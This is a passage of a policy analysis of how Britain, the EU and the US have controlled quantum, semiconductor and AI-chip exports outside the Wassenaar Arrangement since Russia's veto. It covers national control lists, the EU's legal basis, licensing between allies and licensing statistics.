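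A new regime would avoid Russia's veto. Its supporters, many of them in the United States, want a smaller group of countries that make the relevant technology, such as South Korea and the Netherlands, and can decide quickly. Such a group could also openly aim to slow China's military progress, which Wassenaar's principles do not allow. Two Swedish industry associations have called for the EU to set up its own regime.

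The main drawback of a Western alternative to Wassenaar would be its narrower reach. India and Turkey belong to Wassenaar and might not join a Western group. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are outside Wassenaar but adopt similar controls, and many governments have built their domestic law around its lists. A group aimed at China would also resemble CoCom, the Cold War body that Wassenaar replaced, and several European governments would probably hesitate to join. These objections have prevailed so far, and in June 2026 SIPRI found that proposals for alternative arrangements had gained little support.

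The third option is to stay in Wassenaar and coordinate outside it. American and EU officials discussed "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024, when the phrase could mean either excluding Russia or carrying on without it. Carrying on without Russia requires the least of governments. They keep the shared lists, use the Vienna meetings to examine proposals, and adopt the blocked ones in their own law. Germany's mechanical engineering association, the VDMA, has asked members to do this with proposals they have already discussed. SIPRI credits Wassenaar with hosting the discussions on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing that preceded the national and EU controls.

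The weakness of this approach is that the cooperating states have no standing forum with a secretariat, a common timetable or a way to settle differences of wording. Russian experts are also entitled to attend the Vienna discussions that produce the controls. Differences between national control lists matter most inside the EU's single market. Dombrovskis warned that a company could freely move an item from a member state that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. The regimes took decades to develop a shared assessment of technologies, and SIPRI's longer-term concern is that controls made outside the regimes disrupt it.

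CSIS quotes the British government's stated aim as to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system", which stops well short of calling for Russia's expulsion or Wassenaar's replacement. In practice, Britain has followed the third option since 2024, staying in Wassenaar while adding national controls.

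## How the UK and its allies control what Wassenaar has not agreed

Britain and its allies get round Russia's veto in three steps. A group of them agrees on the wording of a control, each member writes it into its own law, and each then makes it easier to export the item to the others.

There is little record of the first step, because no treaty or standing body ties the group together. The Department for Business and Trade told Parliament in the explanatory memorandum to Britain's 2024 controls that the United Kingdom had committed to adopt them "along with a number of like-minded countries". It did not name the countries or say where they had made the commitment.

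The entries themselves are better evidence of a common draft. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department numbered its new controls on quantum computers 4A906, on cryogenic cooling systems 3A904 and on gate-all-around technology 3E905. The EU and Britain later used the same numbers for these subjects, with a 5 in place of the 9: 4A506, 3A504 and 3E505. The American and British entries for quantum computers both start at 34 qubits. Officials in several capitals are unlikely to have picked that figure independently. They probably took the draft from Vienna, where Wassenaar's members had already discussed quantum computers at length.

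### National controls in 2024

Six governments brought new controls into force between March and September 2024.

| In force | State | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | France | Quantum computers; equipment for designing, making and testing advanced chips |
| 1 April | United Kingdom | Quantum computers, AI chips, chipmaking equipment, industrial 3D printing |
| 20 July | Canada | Quantum computers and advanced semiconductors |
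| 6 September | United States | Quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around technology, industrial 3D printing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | Two older models of ASML lithography machine |
| September | Japan | Quantum computers, scanning electron microscopes, gate-all-around technology |

Unlike the other measures, the Dutch order was meant at least as much to take back licensing decisions about a Dutch company as to fill a gap in Wassenaar's list. The United States already controlled both models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. After the order, ASML applied to The Hague for these licences instead of Washington.

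### Three rounds of British amendments

In April 2024, British ministers used their national security powers under the Export Control Act 2002 to add three entries to Schedule 3 of the Export Control Order 2008. They did not need an international agreement to do this. PL9013 covered chips, chipmaking equipment and components for quantum computers. PL9014 covered quantum computers and machines containing fast chips, and PL9015 covered 3D printers and ceramic coatings. In the UK government's published text, the PL9013 controls apply to exports "to any destination", so sales to both American and Chinese laboratories needed a licence.

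These entries lasted about 20 months. On 16 December 2025 ministers deleted them and moved their contents into Annex I of the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation, as 17 entries with the EU's 500-series numbers. They also added six new entries. Four are for chipmaking: machines that grow crystal layers, lithography machines, deposition equipment, and the membranes that protect extreme ultraviolet masks. The other two cover certain metal and alloy powders, and electronic assemblies containing chips that the user can reconfigure.

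The main reason for the move was Northern Ireland, where the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/29* (2025) explained that it would avoid duplicate controls. The 2008 Order applies there, and the EU's own 500-series entries had applied there since 15 November, so for a month a company in Belfast had to check the same quantum component against two lists.

Ministers also wanted to "ensure that UK controls reflect the latest international standards", according to the explanatory memorandum quoted in Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists*. That phrase overstates the status of the entries, which no multilateral regime has adopted. The standard was the EU's list. Britain had controlled most of these items for 19 months before the EU did, then gave up its own numbering and some of its wording to match. Companies that export from both sides of the Irish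 Sea gain a single set of codes, but Britain will find it harder to depart from the EU's drafting, even where it acted first.

The third round fits that pattern. Ministers laid SI 2026/1150 before Parliament on 3 November 2026, and it was due to take effect on 1 December, "subject to parliamentary procedure". If they used the negative procedure, as they did in 2024 and May 2025, the regulations took effect that day unless either House had annulled them. The notice copied by Mr. Sanctions describes two sets of changes. The first comes from the 2025 reviews of the multilateral regimes, including Wassenaar. Wassenaar members agreed 40 recommendations in December 2025, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The second updates the controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, as part of the UK's "wider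 international commitments". These subjects largely match those of the EU's latest update, published 12 days before the British regulations were due to take effect.

### The EU's legal argument

The European Commission has less freedom than a British minister, because Article 17(1) of Regulation 2021/821 lets it amend the EU list only "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the regimes, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*. A member state can also keep its own national list, and each of the others can then decide whether to require licences for the items on it. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission was still publishing a compilation of these lists in July 2026.

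In a White Paper of January 2024, the European Commission suggested using Article 17(1) for items that some members of a regime had supported and others had blocked. It first used the article this way in September 2025. To justify the new entries, it relied on the member states' statement that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement" (European Commission, 2025). It used the same basis for the update it announced in September 2026, which adds some advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies, according to The Brussels Times. The software company AEB notes in *Check your material master* (2026) that the EU published this update as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 on 19 November.

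There is a reasonable case that a government can accept a commitment "as a member" of a regime even if the regime itself adopted nothing. Article 17(1) refers to what the member states have accepted, not to what the regime has decided. Wassenaar's own decisions are political promises that each state carries out in its national law, so a promise by 26 members to control an item they had negotiated in Vienna is not very different. In its 2026 report on its delegated powers, the European Commission treats promises like that of the 26 as a second category, alongside "decisions taken within multilateral export control regimes".

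The difficulty is that Wassenaar works by consensus, so membership does not commit states to a text that one member has blocked. The other members can still promise each other to adopt it, but that looks more like an agreement among EU governments than a commitment that comes from membership. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* gives a similar description, in which the regimes could not agree on the items unanimously but EU member states endorsed them. Cyprus complicates the matter because it is one of the states that "all accepted" the commitments, yet it is not a member of Wassenaar. The word "also" may be there to allow for that. If a joint declaration is enough, Article 17(1) sets only a weak limit, since the member states could add almost any item they had once raised in Vienna.

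The argument is strained but will probably hold. All 27 governments supported the 2025 update, and neither the Council nor the European Parliament blocked it. An exporter refused a licence would have the strongest reason to challenge the update, and a court would then have to decide what "commitments" means. Amending the regulation itself would be safer but much slower.

### Easier licences between allies

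Controls that apply to every destination also hinder trade between the countries that adopted them. To address this, the US rule that introduced the September 2024 controls also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. It lets a company send a listed item without an individual licence to a country that has an equivalent control. The US commerce department keeps a table of which countries qualify for each item, and Britain was in the first version.

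The exception also gives governments an incentive to copy an entry, because doing so makes it easier for their laboratories and factories to get the American equipment that the entry covers. This is probably one reason why the national texts are so similar.

Britain's open general export licences do not require equivalent controls in this way. On 25 June 2026, ECJU merged two of them, one for EU member states and another, GEA001, for close partners including the United States and Japan. The new licence also covers South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*. ECJU expects it to remove the need for more than 500 individual applications a year, or about 3% of the 14,849 standard individual export licence applications it received in 2025. Exporters registered for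 the older licences can keep using them until 1 April 2027.

The British licence's list of countries only loosely follows membership of the regimes. South Korea belongs to all four of the main regimes, but Singapore, Chile and Uruguay belong to none, as Squire Patton Boggs point out. Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new Open General Export Licence for dual-use items* describes the destinations simply as "low-risk".

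Moving the new controls into Annex I in December 2025 may also have made licensing easier. GEA001 covered items in Annex I, with some exceptions, but not the national entries in Schedule 3, so it could cover the new controls only after the move. ECJU revised six other open licences on the same day to reflect the new entries, according to its *NTE 2025/33* (2025).

### The American rule on remote access

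In November 2026 the United States adopted a control that goes well beyond the common texts. Earlier rules required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

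A data centre that takes on such customers later must also get a licence, and data centres that already had such customers were given 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to comply. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these five countries unacceptable. Five months earlier, Britain had added Singapore to its open licence for low-risk destinations. The two decisions do not necessarily conflict, because an open licence can exclude particular items, but the two governments judge Singapore differently.

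Britain does not appear to have an equivalent rule. Its entries for AI chips apply when a chip, or a computer containing one, leaves the country, so they do not cover a company in Shanghai that rents time on a chip in Slough. The nearest British tools are the end-use controls, which can require a licence for unlisted items intended for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in an embargoed country. Unlike the American rule, which depends mainly on where the customer has its headquarters, these controls depend on the customer's purpose.

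The American rule fills part of this gap because it applies to data centres in Britain that use the chips it covers. Their operators may need US permission to provide a service that British law does not control. The bureau also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a worse status under US export controls, whereas Wassenaar members work by agreeing a common text.

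### What the licensing figures show

The government's headline figures do not show how many licences it has granted or refused for the new entries. The annual report for 2025 breaks down refusals by licensing criterion, so a reader cannot tell a refusal for a quantum refrigerator from one for a night-vision camera. The government also does not yet publish what companies shipped under their licences, although ECJU is working on this with the tax and customs authority.

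The totals show no sign of a general clampdown. Officials refused 508 standard individual licences in 2025, or 3.6% of completed applications, down from 611 and 4.6% the year before. In the first quarter of 2026, just after the 500-series entries came in, they refused 110 out of 2,705 standard export licences, or about 4%, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Strategic export controls commentary*. That was slightly below the 2025 share on the same measure.

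China has remained a large market for licensed goods. Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025) reports that Britain issued 808 permanent standard licences for China in 2024, the year of the first national controls, more than for any other country. China was also the main destination for the EU's individual and general authorisations that year, with 25% of their value, and equipment for making and testing semiconductors accounted for 9%, according to the European Commission. Neither set of figures includes the amount of chipmaking equipment that went to China.

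Refusals under Britain's military end-use control, which applies to items that are not on any list, fell from 447 in 2023 to 296 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The new lists might explain this fall, because officials no longer need the end-use control to stop exports of a technology once it is listed. But refusals on national security grounds also fell, from 180 in 2024 to 113 in 2025, and they would probably have risen if cases had simply moved there from the end-use control.

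The evidence that these controls slow licensing is a little firmer. In 2025 ECJU completed 53% of standard applications on its new online system within 20 working days, against a target of 70%. The change of system and complex cases linked to Russia, Ukraine and the Middle East caused most of the delays, but officials also blame closer checks on emerging technologies.

In 2025 the National Security Council approved a review of these technologies, which found the British system "agile and effective" at managing their risks. The government published some of the review's conclusions in its annual report but gave no figures to support that finding.

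### Objections to the national controls

Ministers have not explained why the controls start at 34 qubits or at a chip performance of 6,000. The 2024 memorandum contains no reason, and the department held no consultation in which companies could have asked for one. The department argued that the threat was serious and that no other policy would achieve the same result. This argument has some merit, because a full explanation could reveal what the government knows about military uses, and Britain could not easily have changed a text it had promised to adopt. But in a consultation, engineers who work with these chips might have spotted the problems that later led the department to rewrite the chip entry.

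The national texts also differ. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes British and EU entries as now "broadly" aligned, but the American threshold for AI chips is lower than the British one. The Dutch control the NXT:1980i, a lithography machine that falls just outside the British entry of December 2025. A buyer could take advantage of a looser rule only if someone in that country can supply the item, and Britain has no manufacturer of such lithography machines. The texts are much closer on quantum equipment, which British companies do make.

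Small companies get no special treatment. The Department for Business and Trade expected a "higher impact" on a few quantum firms, but argued that any relief for small businesses would undermine the controls. That is hard to dispute, since a cooling system is equally useful to a foreign weapons laboratory whether a small or large company made it. The department was less convincing when it ruled out a formal review of the regulations. It said they had no discernible economic effect, but it had just predicted one for the quantum sector. Open licences help with sales to allies, and in 2025 ECJU began meetings with businesses and research organisations affected by the military end-use control.

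The hardest objection to answer is that one country may not know what another has refused. Wassenaar members notify each other of refusals only for items on the shared lists, which exclude the 500 series. If Britain refuses a licence to export a quantum refrigerator, Japan or Canada may approve the same sale without knowing. EU governments share refusals under their own regulation, but Britain left that system with Brexit, and ECJU's notices on the new entries mention no replacement. Officials can still warn each other informally, and ECJU reports regular contact with the Commission and EU member states. The 2025 review called for "greater international coordination with partners", and a shared record of refusals would be an obvious first step.
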